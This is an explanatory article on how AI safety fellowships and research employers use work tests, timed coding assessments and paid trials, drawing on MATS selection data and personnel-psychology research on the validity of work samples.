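# Work tests and paid trial tasks for selecting AI safety fellows

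## What work tests and paid trials are, and where they come in an application

A work test is a marked task, similar to the work of the post, that an organisation gives applicants as part of its selection process. Work tests are common in AI safety, the field of research that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Both fellowships and employers use them, in three main forms.

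A timed coding assessment is a programming test taken in one sitting and usually scored by software. Many of the technical mentors at MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, have required one from CodeSignal, a company that supplies online coding tests. A take-home task is research or engineering work that applicants do in their own time, within a set number of hours. In late 2025 MATS gave the example of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, whose applicants did about 12 hours of research on a problem. A paid trial is days to months of real or realistic work, after which the organisation decides whether to keep the person. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has usually ended its hiring process with a trial of a few weeks.

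Several programmes begin their selection process with a 20-minute reasoning test. It measures general ability and does not resemble the work in a research job, so it is not a work test.

### Why fellowships set them

An AI safety fellowship is a funded, full-time research placement in which someone new to the field works under an experienced researcher, the mentor. Most last between 10 weeks and 6 months. MATS runs for 10 to 12 weeks, after which fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. LASR Labs, a London programme, puts people into teams of three or four, which each write one paper over 13 weeks.

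Fellowship places are few and expensive to fund. MATS selects about 4–7% of its applicants. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it offers each fellow housing, food, a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing and at least an hour a week with a mentor.

Applicants often have thin track records. Anthropic says its four-month fellowship requires no PhD, machine learning experience or published papers. Past participants at LASR Labs range from undergraduates to engineers with a decade at Google to people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety. A mentor can't easily rank a physicist against a software engineer from their CVs, but giving both the same task at least produces two comparable pieces of work. This is a reason to use work tests only if doing well on the task goes with doing well in the fellowship.

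### One funnel: MATS Summer 2026

The MATS round for Summer 2026 is the best-documented example of where tests fall in an application. The numbers come from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of selection data from five cohorts, dated 10 May 2026 and not peer reviewed. The round was the largest of the five: 2,210 people completed an application, against 878 three cohorts earlier (MATS, *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*). It was also the first round with a centralised review. Before that, the streams did most of the reviewing. A stream is a mentor or group of mentors that has its own research subject and makes its own final choice of fellows.

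Stage 1 was a form about background, experience and motivation, which MATS (2026) told applicants would take one to two hours. A language model then screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum bar. Of 2,203 applicants, counted after merging duplicate records, 1,991 (90%) passed (MATS, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*).

Stage 2 did most of the cutting. A language model graded what applicants had sent in against a set of rubrics. For the empirical track, which covers experimental research and which 1,683 people had ticked, MATS combined the grades into one composite score between 0 and 4:

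composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution grade was itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). MATS also multiplied the research-skills grade by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how close the applicant's experience was to the streams they wanted. An applicant with a 3 for research skills in an adjacent field, a 2 for technical execution and a 3 for soft skills would get 0.50 × (3 × 0.85) + 0.35 × 2 + 0.15 × 3, or about 2.4. That was roughly the average for empirical applicants who reached stage 3.

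This formula included no work test. MATS collected CodeSignal scores in stage 2 but kept them separate from the composite. Their main formal use was to advance some applicants by a separate route. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* lists 14 people whom MATS advanced for a coding score in the top tenth.

In stage 3, applicants chose particular streams, and the streams set their own tests. Many empirical streams opted into a shared "research taste" test, in which the applicant judges a hypothetical research direction; 393 people took it. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream called Megastream, which used a five-hour research-engineering take-home. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that Megastream looked at all of the roughly 600 empirical applicants who had advanced, sent the task to between 80 and 112 of them, received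 87 completed attempts and made 6 offers. Failing one stream's test did not end an application. Of the 80 people Megastream turned down after the take-home, 29% were still ranked by at least one other stream.

Across all tracks, 519 people received a work test, an interview or a place on a stream's list from at least one stream. Streams ranked 189 of them. MATS made 126 offers, which it elsewhere rounds to about 120, and put the other 63 people on a waiting list. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 people accepted.

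The size of stage 3 needs some care, because MATS gives several figures for it:

- About 600 is the number of empirical applicants whom the composite score advanced.
- 804 is the number of people, over all tracks, whose record shows stage 3 or later as the furthest stage they reached.
- 1,059 is the number, again over all tracks, with at least one stage 3 stream application on file. This is the sample in MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?*

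Side routes into stage 3 explain part of the spread on the empirical track. Besides the 14 people with high coding scores, MATS added 133 because they were recommended for particular streams. MATS does not explain why at least 255 people have a stream application on file but an earlier stage recorded as their furthest. The funnel above uses 804, while analyses of the empirical track alone use 791, the number of its applicants with a stream application on file.

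### What programmes ask for now

The MATS process has already changed. The newest round, Winter 2027, closed to applicants on 6 September 2026 and starts on 19 January 2027. Its first form includes a 20-minute reasoning test on numerical literacy, probability and spatial reasoning. Empirical applicants who pass it then take one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical implementation, and the coding assessment lasts 3 to 5 hours. Only those who advance apply to streams. Applicants on the other tracks go straight from the form to the streams. Mentors then set their own interviews and work tests, as before, and MATS matches fellows to streams using both sides' rankings.

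Applicants to the empirical track now take a standardised test before they reach the streams, whereas in the summer the main screen was a grading of their application materials. This is a little surprising, since the analysis of 10 May had advised MATS to drop CodeSignal or give it less weight. MATS does not say on its application page who supplies the new coding assessment or how much the score counts.

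Other organisations publish less detail. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, handles applications for Anthropic's Fellows Program and runs its own fellowship, Astra. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists the steps for Astra's experimental side. On the strategy side, each mentor can ask for work tests or writing samples. GovAI, which researches AI governance, uses the same three rounds in its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* and *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*.

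Two employers, METR and Epoch AI, can be compared with the fellowships. METR now describes its hiring process as a combination or subset of several steps, so an applicant may not go through all of them. Its clearest statement on pay is in a 2024 *research assistant* posting, where it promised a competitive hourly rate for any work test expected to take two hours or more. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, listed its steps in the June 2025 version of *Our Hiring Process*.

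| Programme or employer | Tasks and interviews, in order | Hours stated | Pay for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Winter 2027 | Reasoning test; coding assessment (empirical track); mentors' own work tests and interviews | 20 minutes; 3–5 hours; varies by stream | Not stated |
| Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 | Technical assessments and interviews; research discussion | Not stated | Not stated |
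| LASR Labs, Winter 2027 | Skills assessment; interview | Not stated | Not stated |
| Constellation, Astra empirical stream, September 2026 | Coding test; work tests; interview | Not stated | Not stated |
| Constellation, Astra strategy stream | Work tests or writing samples, set by the mentor; interview | Not stated | Not stated |
| GovAI, Winter 2027 | Reasoning test; remote work test; interview | About 20 minutes for the reasoning test | Work test paid |
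| METR, staff | Code screen; take-home work tests; interviews; in-person work trial | Not stated | In 2024, paid from 2 hours up |
| Epoch AI, staff | Coding interview; technical interview; manager's interview; take-home task | 5–10 hours for the take-home | Paid |

Programmes all follow much the same order, with machine-scored tests early, while the pool is large, and tasks that a researcher has to read later, when few applicants remain. Epoch AI goes furthest, setting its take-home task last, after three interviews. It is also the only organisation in the table that states both the length of its take-home and that the work is paid.

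### Six terms for judging a test

Whether a test is good depends on what its scores predict. Personnel psychology, the study of how organisations choose people, has a few terms for this.

A *predictor* is a measure an organisation takes before selecting applicants, such as an applicant's CodeSignal score. A *criterion* is the later outcome that the predictor is meant to forecast, such as a mentor's rating of that applicant's research at the end of the fellowship. The choice of criterion matters a great deal. In MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the CodeSignal score predicted who got into three cohorts but not how mentors later rated them.

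*Validity* is the correlation between predictor and criterion, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect forecast). A negative value would mean that people with higher scores tended to do worse. If a test has a validity of 0.4, a straight-line forecast predicts that an applicant who scores one standard deviation above average will get a mentor rating 0.4 standard deviations above average.

Many selection outcomes are yes or no, and analysts often measure how well a score predicts them with the *AUC* ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a randomly chosen selected applicant scored above a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that at least one stream ranked 147 of the 1,683 empirical applicants in Summer 2026, and that the composite score had an AUC of 0.82. This means that a randomly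 chosen ranked applicant would have a higher composite score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 82% of the time.

The *selection ratio* is the share of applicants an organisation accepts. For MATS in Summer 2026 it was 126 out of 2,203, or 5.7%. The lower the ratio, the more an organisation can gain from a test of a given validity, because it can take only the top scorers. If it had to accept nine applicants in ten, even an excellent test would make little difference.

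*Range restriction* is the weakening of a correlation when it is computed only among people already chosen, whose scores vary less. It lowers the AUC too. Among the 791 empirical applicants with a stream application on file, the composite's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.68. Most of the low scorers had gone, and the smaller differences in score among the remaining applicants predicted less well who would succeed.

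Neither number quite measures how well the composite would have sorted the whole pool. MATS used the composite to decide who could reach the streams, so most low scorers had no chance of being ranked, and each of them counts as a correct prediction in the 0.82. The 0.68 avoids most of that problem, but it covers only the people who got through. To measure the composite on the whole pool, MATS would have had to send the streams some applicants rejected on their composite scores, without telling the streams which ones they were.

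## What personnel psychology says a work sample can predict

Employers in other fields have compared test scores with later job performance for decades, and personnel psychologists have pooled the results. Their closest equivalent to a fellowship's work test is the *work sample test*, a standardised test made of tasks taken from the job. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) counts a test as a work sample only if people carry out job tasks, or close copies of them, under standard procedures, and if experts in the occupation helped design the scoring system. It excludes written tests of job knowledge and tests in which people only describe what they would do.

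A 12-hour research problem fits this definition well if the mentor marks every attempt the same way. The research taste test at MATS is harder to classify, because judging a research direction is part of a researcher's job but the applicant doesn't carry out any research.

### Samples and signs

The reasoning behind work samples goes back to a distinction that Wernimont and Campbell drew in 1968, which Smith (1991) describes in *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*, a review for the US National Research Council. An employer can use a test as a *sign* by measuring a trait that supposedly underlies good performance, such as reasoning ability or conscientiousness. It can also use the test as a *sample* by watching the applicant do the work, or something very like it, and assuming that they will keep behaving the same way.

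Wernimont and Campbell started from the view that past performance is the best predictor of future performance. They advised employers to search an applicant's work history for examples of the behaviour the job requires, and to set a work sample or simulation if they found none. Many fellowship applicants have no such examples.

Most real tests fall between a sign and a sample. The 20-minute reasoning test that several programmes use is clearly a sign. A coding test is a sample of programming, but if the fellow's job is to choose experiments and interpret the results, it is mostly a sign of whatever makes people good at that work.

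Smith lists several explanations of why work samples might predict well. The simplest is that the employer has less to infer, because behaviour on the test is nearly the same as behaviour in the job. A complex task may also draw on combinations of abilities that separate tests of each ability miss, and it can bring out someone's working habits. A less favourable explanation is that a work sample partly measures experience, so it may pick out people who have done the task before but have no special aptitude for it.

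A test that closely resembles the job doesn't always predict performance well. Campion (1972) had maintenance mechanics at a food company do four jobs, including repairing a gearbox and aligning a motor. Their scores correlated with supervisors' ratings on all three scales, while the paper-and-pencil tests he gave them had no statistically significant correlations with the ratings. Inskeep (1971) gave sewing-machine operators three tests modelled on shirt-making operations and compared the scores with their piece-rate earnings. All three correlations were within .08 of zero.

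### How .54 became .33

For years the standard figure for the validity of work samples was .54. It comes from *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many earlier studies. *The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) repeated the figure in a summary of 19 selection methods, in which work samples had the highest validity. That summary had more than 6,500 citations by 2023.

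The evidence behind the .54 was weak. It traces back to a narrative review by Asher and Sciarrino from 1974, before psychologists had developed meta-analysis. When Roth, Bobko and McFarland went back over the older literature, they found three problems with that review:

- Asher and Sciarrino had counted some job knowledge tests and situational judgement tests as work samples.
- Some of the studies had compared only the best and worst thirds of a group. Leaving out the middle third makes a correlation look larger than it is.
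- In some studies the people who judged job performance had given the test themselves or knew the scores. This is criterion contamination, and in the six contaminated results that Roth, Bobko and McFarland pooled separately, the average correlation was .69.

They then ran a new meta-analysis that excluded all of these. It covered 54 studies and 10,469 people, and the average observed correlation between work sample scores and job performance was .26. Correlations published up to 1982 averaged .31 and later ones .25.

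The .26 becomes .33 after a correction for errors in the measurement of job performance. Most studies use supervisors' ratings as the criterion, and two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree. The usual estimate of the correlation between their ratings, called the reliability, is about .60. Noise in the ratings lowers the correlation with any test, however good the test is. To estimate what the correlation would be with perfectly measured performance, psychologists divide by the square root of the reliability:

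corrected validity = observed validity ÷ √reliability

Dividing the observed correlation of .26 by the square root of the performance measure's reliability corrects for error in that measure. For supervisors' ratings, with a reliability of .60, the result is about .34. Some studies used objective measures such as output, for which Roth, Bobko and McFarland assumed a reliability of .80, and the result is about .29. Their combined estimate was .33.

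The corrected figure is the right one for deciding whether to use a test, because an organisation cares about how well people do the work rather than one supervisor's opinion of it. But a programme that compares test scores with a single mentor's ratings should expect a lower figure, like the uncorrected one.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, re-examined the whole 1998 list and kept the estimate of .33. The table gives their estimates for the methods most relevant to fellowships. A structured interview puts the same questions to every candidate and marks the answers on a fixed scheme. A situational judgement test describes a situation and asks for the best response. Validity varies between workplaces, so the fourth column shows the level the researchers expect it to exceed in about nine settings out of ten. The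 last column shows the gap between the average scores of white and Black test-takers, in standard deviations.

| Selection method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Nine in ten settings exceed | White–Black gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 | .23 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 | .54 |
| Work sample test | .54 | .33 | .21 | .67 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 | .79 |
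| Situational judgement test (best response) | Not included | .26 | .13 | .39 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 | .32 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 | .49 |

Work samples no longer lead the list, but their results vary less between settings than those of structured interviews. A cautious employer might reasonably prefer work samples, with a mean of .33 and a lower bound of .21, to structured interviews, with a mean of .42 and a lower bound of .18. Years of relevant experience before hiring, in the bottom row, predict almost nothing, so a fellowship programme that screens on length of experience loses very little by using a test instead.

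The top four methods other than cognitive ability (structured interviews, job knowledge tests, work samples and a scored form of biographical questionnaire) all use content specific to the job. Sackett and colleagues take this as support for samples over signs. The ranking needs some caution, though, because the figure for each method comes from different studies of different people. In an earlier project, Sackett and other colleagues looked only at studies in which the same people took both a cognitive ability test and an assessment centre, a set of simulated work exercises that trained observers mark. Separate meta-analyses had put ability tests ahead, .51 to .37, but in these studies assessment centres were the better predictor, .44 to .22.

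### The dispute over range restriction

Between 1998 and 2022, the estimated validity of work samples fell by .21 and that of cognitive ability tests by .20. The estimate for work samples fell because Roth, Bobko and McFarland had gathered better studies, while the estimate for cognitive ability tests fell mainly because Sackett and colleagues rejected a correction for range restriction.

For cognitive ability, the observed correlation behind the 1998 figure was .28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to .36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to .51. The second correction assumed that the spread of employees' scores was .67 times that of applicants' scores.

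Sackett and colleagues thought this correction was far too large. About 80% of the studies in this literature are *concurrent*, meaning that researchers give the test to people already in the job, whom the employer chose in some other way. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the spread of scores shrinks to .60 of its original size. If the employer hires the top 30% on something else that correlates .50 with the test, the spread shrinks only to about .90. It would shrink to .67 only if selection were very severe and the hiring method correlated at least .80 with the test. Earlier authors had measured range restriction in the few studies of real applicants, where it can be large, and then applied that estimate to all the others. Sackett and colleagues admit that they had used and taught these methods themselves.

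Several psychologists disagree. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, described conditions under which range restriction matters even among current employees. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argued that employers select for ability even without a test, by looking at education and holding interviews, and that people drift towards jobs that suit their ability. He also objected that the 2022 estimate mixes simple and complex jobs, although ability predicts performance better in complex ones. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* goes further and argues that analysts should correct the vast majority of concurrent results for range restriction, since many reports contain the standard deviations they need.

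Sackett and his co-authors replied that they support a correction whenever the information for it exists, but that most meta-analyses lack that information. *Revisiting the design of selection systems* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that the conditions Oh, Le and Roth describe can occur, but calls it implausible that the average study met them.

The critics are right that when the amount of range restriction is unknown, leaving out the correction is also an assumption, and it puts the estimate at the low end. This matters less for work samples than for cognitive ability, the critics' main subject. The 2005 meta-analysis, which Roth co-wrote along with the 2023 criticism, made no correction for range restriction either, because the studies gave too little information. Sackett and colleagues calculated that correcting for the largest restriction they consider plausible would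 raise the estimate for work samples from .33 to .36. Getting back to about .50 would require assuming that every employer in the data hired the half of applicants who scored highest on the work sample itself, which is very unlikely in studies of existing staff.

Newer data suggest that corrections explain only part of the drop in the estimated validity of cognitive ability tests. Sackett (2023) reports a meta-analysis of 153 samples and 40,740 people, using only studies from this century. The observed correlation was .16, well below the uncorrected .28 behind the 1998 figure, and the corrected estimate was .22. This makes it less likely that a reasoning test is better than a good work sample at predicting how well people do a job they already know.

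### What a validity of .33 is worth

The gain from choosing people by test score is proportional to the correlation between score and performance, so a test with a validity of .33 delivers about a third of the gain that a perfect forecast would. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in performance that the score accounts for, which is about 11% here (.33²). That figure understates how useful the test is for selection.

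Two other calculations are easier to interpret. Both assume that scores and performance follow the usual bell curve together.

If a programme splits its applicants at the median score, a validity of .33 implies that about 61% of the high scorers (½ + arcsin(.33)/π) would turn out to be above-median performers. Random selection would give 50%, and the old validity figure of .54 would have given 68%.

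Suppose the fellowship takes the top fifth of applicants on the score alone. The top fifth of a bell curve averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, so these applicants should perform about 1.40 × .33, or .46, standard deviations better than the average applicant. With the old figure, the gain would have been .76. At the 5.7% selection ratio for MATS Summer 2026, the same calculation gives about .66, although no fellowship picks on one test alone and not everyone accepts an offer.

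A gain of .46 is an average, and many individual choices would still be wrong. About 31% of the people in that top fifth would perform worse than the average applicant. A programme with hundreds of applicants can benefit from such a test over several rounds, but the applicants it rejects have good reason to doubt that their own results are a good measure of how they would have performed.

### What a work sample adds to a reasoning test

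Programmes rarely rely on a work sample alone. MATS now gives everyone a reasoning test first, so its coding and research assessments should be judged by how much they add to what that test predicts, which is called their incremental validity.

How much a work sample adds to a test of general cognitive ability depends on how far the two overlap. Roth, Bobko and McFarland found an average correlation of .32 between them. They thought this was probably too low, since military studies that corrected for range restriction pointed to about .48. Hunter (1986), who pooled a dozen studies, found that cognitive ability predicts scores on objective work samples much better than it predicts supervisors' ratings. So a work sample partly measures the same general ability that a reasoning test measures in less time.

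When Roth, Bobko and McFarland put both measures into one forecast of job performance, the work sample raised the correlation by .06 over ability alone. The 1998 figures had implied twice that. The standard formula for combining two predictors is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the validities of the two tests, r₁₂ is the correlation between them and R is the validity of the best combination. With the 1998 values of .51 for ability, .54 for work samples and .38 for the overlap, R is .63, the figure that Schmidt and Hunter published. The work sample adds .12.

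With the 2022 estimates and an overlap of .32, adding a work sample to an ability test raises R by .08, from .31 to .39. With an overlap of .48 the gain is .06, the same as Roth, Bobko and McFarland found. In the top-fifth example, a gain of .08 raises average performance by about .12 standard deviations, which is real but small for a test that takes several hours.

The result changes if ability predicts as weakly as the newer studies suggest. With a validity of .22 for ability and an overlap of .32, the two tests together have a validity of .35. The work sample then adds .13 to the reasoning test, while the reasoning test adds only .02 to the work sample. The dispute about cognitive ability therefore matters for fellowships, because a work test set after a reasoning test adds more when the reasoning test predicts less.

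### Differences between groups

Psychologists long believed that work samples show smaller differences between ethnic groups than ability tests do, and recommended them partly for that reason. *Work Sample Tests in Personnel Selection* (Roth, Bobko and colleagues, 2008) describes this as the general view. The estimates in Sackett and colleagues' table support it only weakly, since they put the gap between white and Black test-takers at .67 standard deviations on work samples and .79 on cognitive ability tests.

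Gaps of this size have large effects when a programme is selective. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread and 20% of white applicants pass, about 7% of Black applicants would pass a work sample with a gap of .67. About 5% would pass a cognitive ability test, and about 14% would pass a structured interview.

Sackett and colleagues compare only Black and white test-takers because most of the data cover those groups. Some of the samples also include current employees, whose scores may differ from those of applicants. The figures come largely from US research, and fellowships recruit from many countries, so the score gap in a fellowship's own pool could be quite different. Sackett and colleagues suggest combining a test that shows a gap with methods that have smaller gaps, rather than dropping the test. Structured interviews are the obvious candidate because their validity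 is also higher.

### How far this carries over to fellows

The .33 comes from 54 studies, 53 of which tested existing staff. Only one followed applicants from the test into the job. Sackett and colleagues point out that the two situations differ in ways nobody has measured well. Employees who take a test for research have little reason to try hard, which would tend to make the test look less predictive than it is. Employees also differ in experience. Someone with five years in the job may get both a higher score and a better rating, so the correlation could partly reflect time in the job. For applicants, the true figure could be above or below .33.

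A bigger difficulty is that work samples are meant for people who already know the work. Schmidt and Hunter listed them as a method for experienced workers, and Sackett and colleagues say in their 2023 paper that they are generally unsuitable for entry-level hiring where people learn the job after they are hired. A fellowship falls between these two cases. Most applicants to an empirical stream can already program and will need to from the first week, so a programming test samples a skill they are supposed to have. A task in interpretability research may instead sample what the fellowship exists to teach. It would then favor applicants who have already had some exposure to the field, though a few weeks of mentoring might remove that advantage.

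The case for a reasoning test is stronger for people who are there to learn than the table suggests. Cognitive ability has long been a very strong predictor of success in education and training, although Sackett and colleagues note that nobody has yet rechecked those results for exaggerated range-restriction corrections. Some older evidence also suggests that written and verbal work samples predict success in training better than they predict job performance. Smith reports that in Asher and Sciarrino's review, 65% of the correlations between verbal work samples and success in training were above .40, compared with 41% of those for job performance. The comparison is only suggestive, because the same review's methods inflated the .54.

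Few if any of the jobs behind the .33 estimate are likely to have been research jobs. The studies Smith describes involve mechanics, police recruits and machine operators, and Sackett and colleagues note that simpler jobs make up more of this literature because they provide larger samples. Roth, Bobko and McFarland sorted their studies by how much information the job requires people to process, on a five-step scale with scientists at the top, and found no clear trend in validity. This is mildly reassuring because it gives no sign that work samples fail in complex jobs, but it doesn't show that they work for research.

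Performance is also harder to rate in complex jobs, where the reliability of ratings is about .48, compared with .60 in simple jobs. If a research task had a true validity of .33, its correlation with a single mentor's rating would be about .33 × √.48, or .23. Any range restriction among the people the programme admitted would lower it further. A fellowship's own records could therefore show little evidence that a useful test works.

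The length of the test matters too. Sackett and colleagues distinguish *maximum* performance, what people can do when trying their hardest for a short time, from *typical* performance, how they work over a long period. A three-hour assessment with a fellowship at stake comes close to measuring maximum performance. Over 10 or 12 weeks, a mentor sees something closer to typical performance, which depends on persistence and on how people respond when an experiment fails. A short test is unlikely to reveal either. Sackett has argued that selecting for maximum performance makes sense where an organisation has the training and leadership to bring everyday work close to it. A fellow who gets an hour a week with a mentor has some of that support, and a member of a LASR Labs team probably has more.

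## Running a timed coding assessment

Software can mark a timed coding assessment, so a programme can set one for a thousand applicants almost as easily as for fifty. The hard part is deciding beforehand which test to use, how long to allow, which languages and tools applicants may use, how to use the score, and whether to permit retakes.

### Buying a test or writing one

MATS used the Industry Coding Assessment, a standard CodeSignal test, in cohorts 7 to 9. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* draws on the scores of 2,317 applicants from those rounds. For Summer 2026, MATS switched to a custom variant called "MATS Chatbot Service".

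The main argument for buying a test is that it saves staff time. CodeSignal's *Industry Coding Framework Datasheet*, which is sales material, says employers spend fewer engineering hours writing questions, holding phone screens and marking answers. A programme can also compare scores between rounds if it keeps the same test.

This test may not suit the applicants, because CodeSignal designed it for senior software developers. A physicist who has written analysis scripts for five years may never have maintained a large program, and could do badly for reasons that matter little in a 12-week research project.

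A custom test can be closer to the fellowship's work, but someone has to write and check it. CodeSignal's *Assessment design best practices* recommends easier questions for tests early in a selection process, so that 60–70 minutes is enough to cover a range of skills. It also recommends writing several versions of each question, similar in difficulty and solution length, which makes it harder for applicants to share answers. Before using a new test, a programme should have a few current fellows take every version under the time limit. If fellows whose research is going well can't get halfway, the test is too long or measures the wrong thing.

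### How the Industry Coding Assessment works

The applicant gets one programming project in four levels. Each level adds requirements to the code written so far, and the earlier functions must keep working. The applicant has 90 minutes, and CodeSignal doesn't expect everyone to finish. The table gives the typical figures from CodeSignal's *Industry Coding Skills Evaluation Framework* (2021).

| Level | What the applicant adds | New functions | Minutes | Total lines of code so far |
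|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple operations, including errors and unusual inputs | 3–4 | 10–15 | 15–20 |
| 2 | Calculations, searches or summaries of the stored data | 1–2 | 20–30 | 30–45 |
| 3 | New features that require reworking the earlier code | 3–5 | 30–60 | 90–130 |
| 4 | A further extension that has to fit the existing design | 1–2 | 30–60 | 110–160 |

The time ranges for the levels add up to between 90 and 165 minutes, so only someone at the fast end on every level would finish in time. The assessment excludes difficult algorithms and third-party libraries. It is hard because candidates must build on their own earlier code in a hurry.

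Scores run from 200 to 600, and CodeSignal's *What are the Industry Coding Assessment ICA rules* explains that only people who submit nothing get 200. CodeSignal groups its test questions into modules and gives each module roughly equal base points, which applicants earn as they solve its questions. It adds bonus points for each module an applicant solves completely, with larger bonuses for modules that are harder and better at separating strong from weak test-takers.

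Applicants also get a label for each skill, from "Developing" to "Expert". CodeSignal has not validated these labels for hiring decisions and advises employers to use only the overall score.

### A worked example

The following problem has the same structure. The applicant writes software for a wall of parcel lockers, beginning at level 1 with three functions:

- `add_locker(name, size)` adds an empty locker.
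- `store(parcel, size)` puts a parcel in the smallest free locker that can hold it and returns the locker's name. If two lockers are the same size, it uses the one that comes first in the alphabet. If no locker will do, it returns nothing.
- `collect(parcel)` empties the locker and returns its name, or returns nothing if the parcel isn't there.

Suppose locker A has size 10 and lockers B and C have size 20. A parcel of size 8 goes into A, and a second parcel of size 8 goes into B because A is full. A parcel of size 15 goes into C, and another of size 15 doesn't fit anywhere. The simplest solution is a table that records which parcel is in which locker. The marking software also tests unusual cases, such as collecting the same parcel twice.

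Level 2 adds `busiest(n)`, which returns the n lockers that have held the most parcels. The function is easy to write, but the table from level 1 keeps no record of a parcel after someone collects it, so the applicant has to go back and add a counter to `store`.

Level 3 adds time limits for stored parcels. The applicant writes `store_at(hour, parcel, size, limit)`, `collect_at(hour, parcel)` and `free_at(hour)`, which returns the number of free lockers. Staff remove a parcel once its limit runs out, so if a parcel goes into locker A at hour 100 with a limit of 48 hours, A is free again from hour 148. The old functions must still give the same answers. A careful applicant rewrites `store` as a call to `store_at` with no limit, instead of hurriedly copying the code and having two versions to maintain.

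Level 4 adds `holder_at(locker, hour)`, which returns the parcel that was in a locker at some earlier hour. An applicant who recorded only the current contents of each locker now has to change every function that stores or collects. An applicant who kept a list of stays for each locker, with the parcel, the start and the end of each stay, needs five lines:

```python
def holder_at(locker, hour):
    for parcel, start, end in stays[locker]:
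        if start <= hour < end:
            return parcel
    return None
```

The same list would have solved level 2, since the number of parcels a locker has held is the length of its list. Two applicants who finished level 1 in 10 minutes can therefore end up far apart because of one early choice.

A programme could mark a timed coding assessment with a simplified version of CodeSignal's scheme. For example, each of four levels could have ten tests worth 2 points each, with bonuses of 2, 4, 6 and 8 points for completing levels 1 to 4, for a total of 100. Someone who completes levels 1 and 2 and passes nine of the ten tests at level 3 gets 20 + 20 + 18 + 2 + 4 = 64. Passing the tenth test would bring the total to 72. The first failed test at level 3 therefore loses 8 points and each further one loses 2, so one small mistake can put an applicant below a pass mark.

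### What the score leaves out

A high score shows that someone can quickly write correct code from a clear specification and organise it so that it is easy to change. In *Advice/Preparation for CodeSignal Industry Coding Framework Test & Reflections*, joshnroy, who scored the full 600 with 20 minutes to spare, called the test a fairly reasonable reflection of what senior engineers do and much closer to real work than the usual algorithm puzzles, though he noted that a senior engineer's project takes hours, days or weeks rather than minutes.

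Fellows on an empirical project need some of the skill that a timed coding assessment tests. They write scripts to run experiments and change them whenever the research question changes, so someone who takes two days to write a two-hour script will run fewer experiments.

The coding test gives applicants a specification, but fellows have to choose a question, decide which comparison would answer it, and write up the result so that other researchers can check it. When a training run goes wrong, often no test fails and the model just learns a little less well than it should. The fellow then has to work out whether the cause is the data, a setting, a mistake in the code or a bad idea. The coding test includes none of this work, and because it excludes third-party libraries, applicants can't use the machine-learning tools they would rely on in the fellowship.

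Software engineering had a weight of about 10.5% (0.35 × 0.30) in MATS's Summer 2026 composite, which is a rough guide to how much this skill should count. A programme that rejects everyone below a certain coding score gives it far more weight than that.

### Setting the time limit and the rules

CodeSignal gives two reasons for a 90-minute limit. Longer tests measure skill more accurately, but people are much less willing to complete tests that take more than two hours. The test is also meant, in large part, to measure how far someone gets in the time allowed. This second reason is weaker for a fellowship, where taking an extra half hour on a script rarely matters.

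MATS's newest coding assessment takes 3 to 5 hours, well beyond the length at which CodeSignal expects people to drop out. It is unclear whether fellowship applicants tolerate long assessments better than job applicants do.

CodeSignal's framework works with any programming language. A free choice lets applicants use the one they know best, but it doesn't make the test equally easy for everyone. joshnroy recommends Python if at all possible, because it makes adding new information to existing code very simple. If the fellows will work in Python, the programme might as well tell applicants so.

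Applicants also need to know whether they may look up documentation, whether the software will record them, and whether they can submit unfinished work. In CodeSignal's published example, applicants earn partial credit for every test their code passes, so they benefit from submitting often. The rules should also cover AI assistants, which can solve many problems of this kind.

### Choosing a pass mark

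A programme can use the score as a hard threshold, as a low floor that removes only the weakest results, or as one input among several. The choice matters most for strong researchers who are slow coders.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the 100 who would do best in the fellowship count as strong researchers. The table shows how many of those 100 the programme would reject at three pass marks. It assumes that scores and performance are jointly normally distributed, with a correlation equal to the test's validity. A validity of .33 is the general estimate for work samples, 0 is close to what MATS found when it compared coding scores with mentors' ratings, and .50 is optimistic.

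| Pass mark | Applicants who go on | Strong researchers lost if validity is 0 | If .33 | If .50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the bottom fifth | 800 | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| Reject the bottom half | 500 | 50 | 27 | 16 |
| Keep only the top fifth | 200 | 80 | 61 | 49 |

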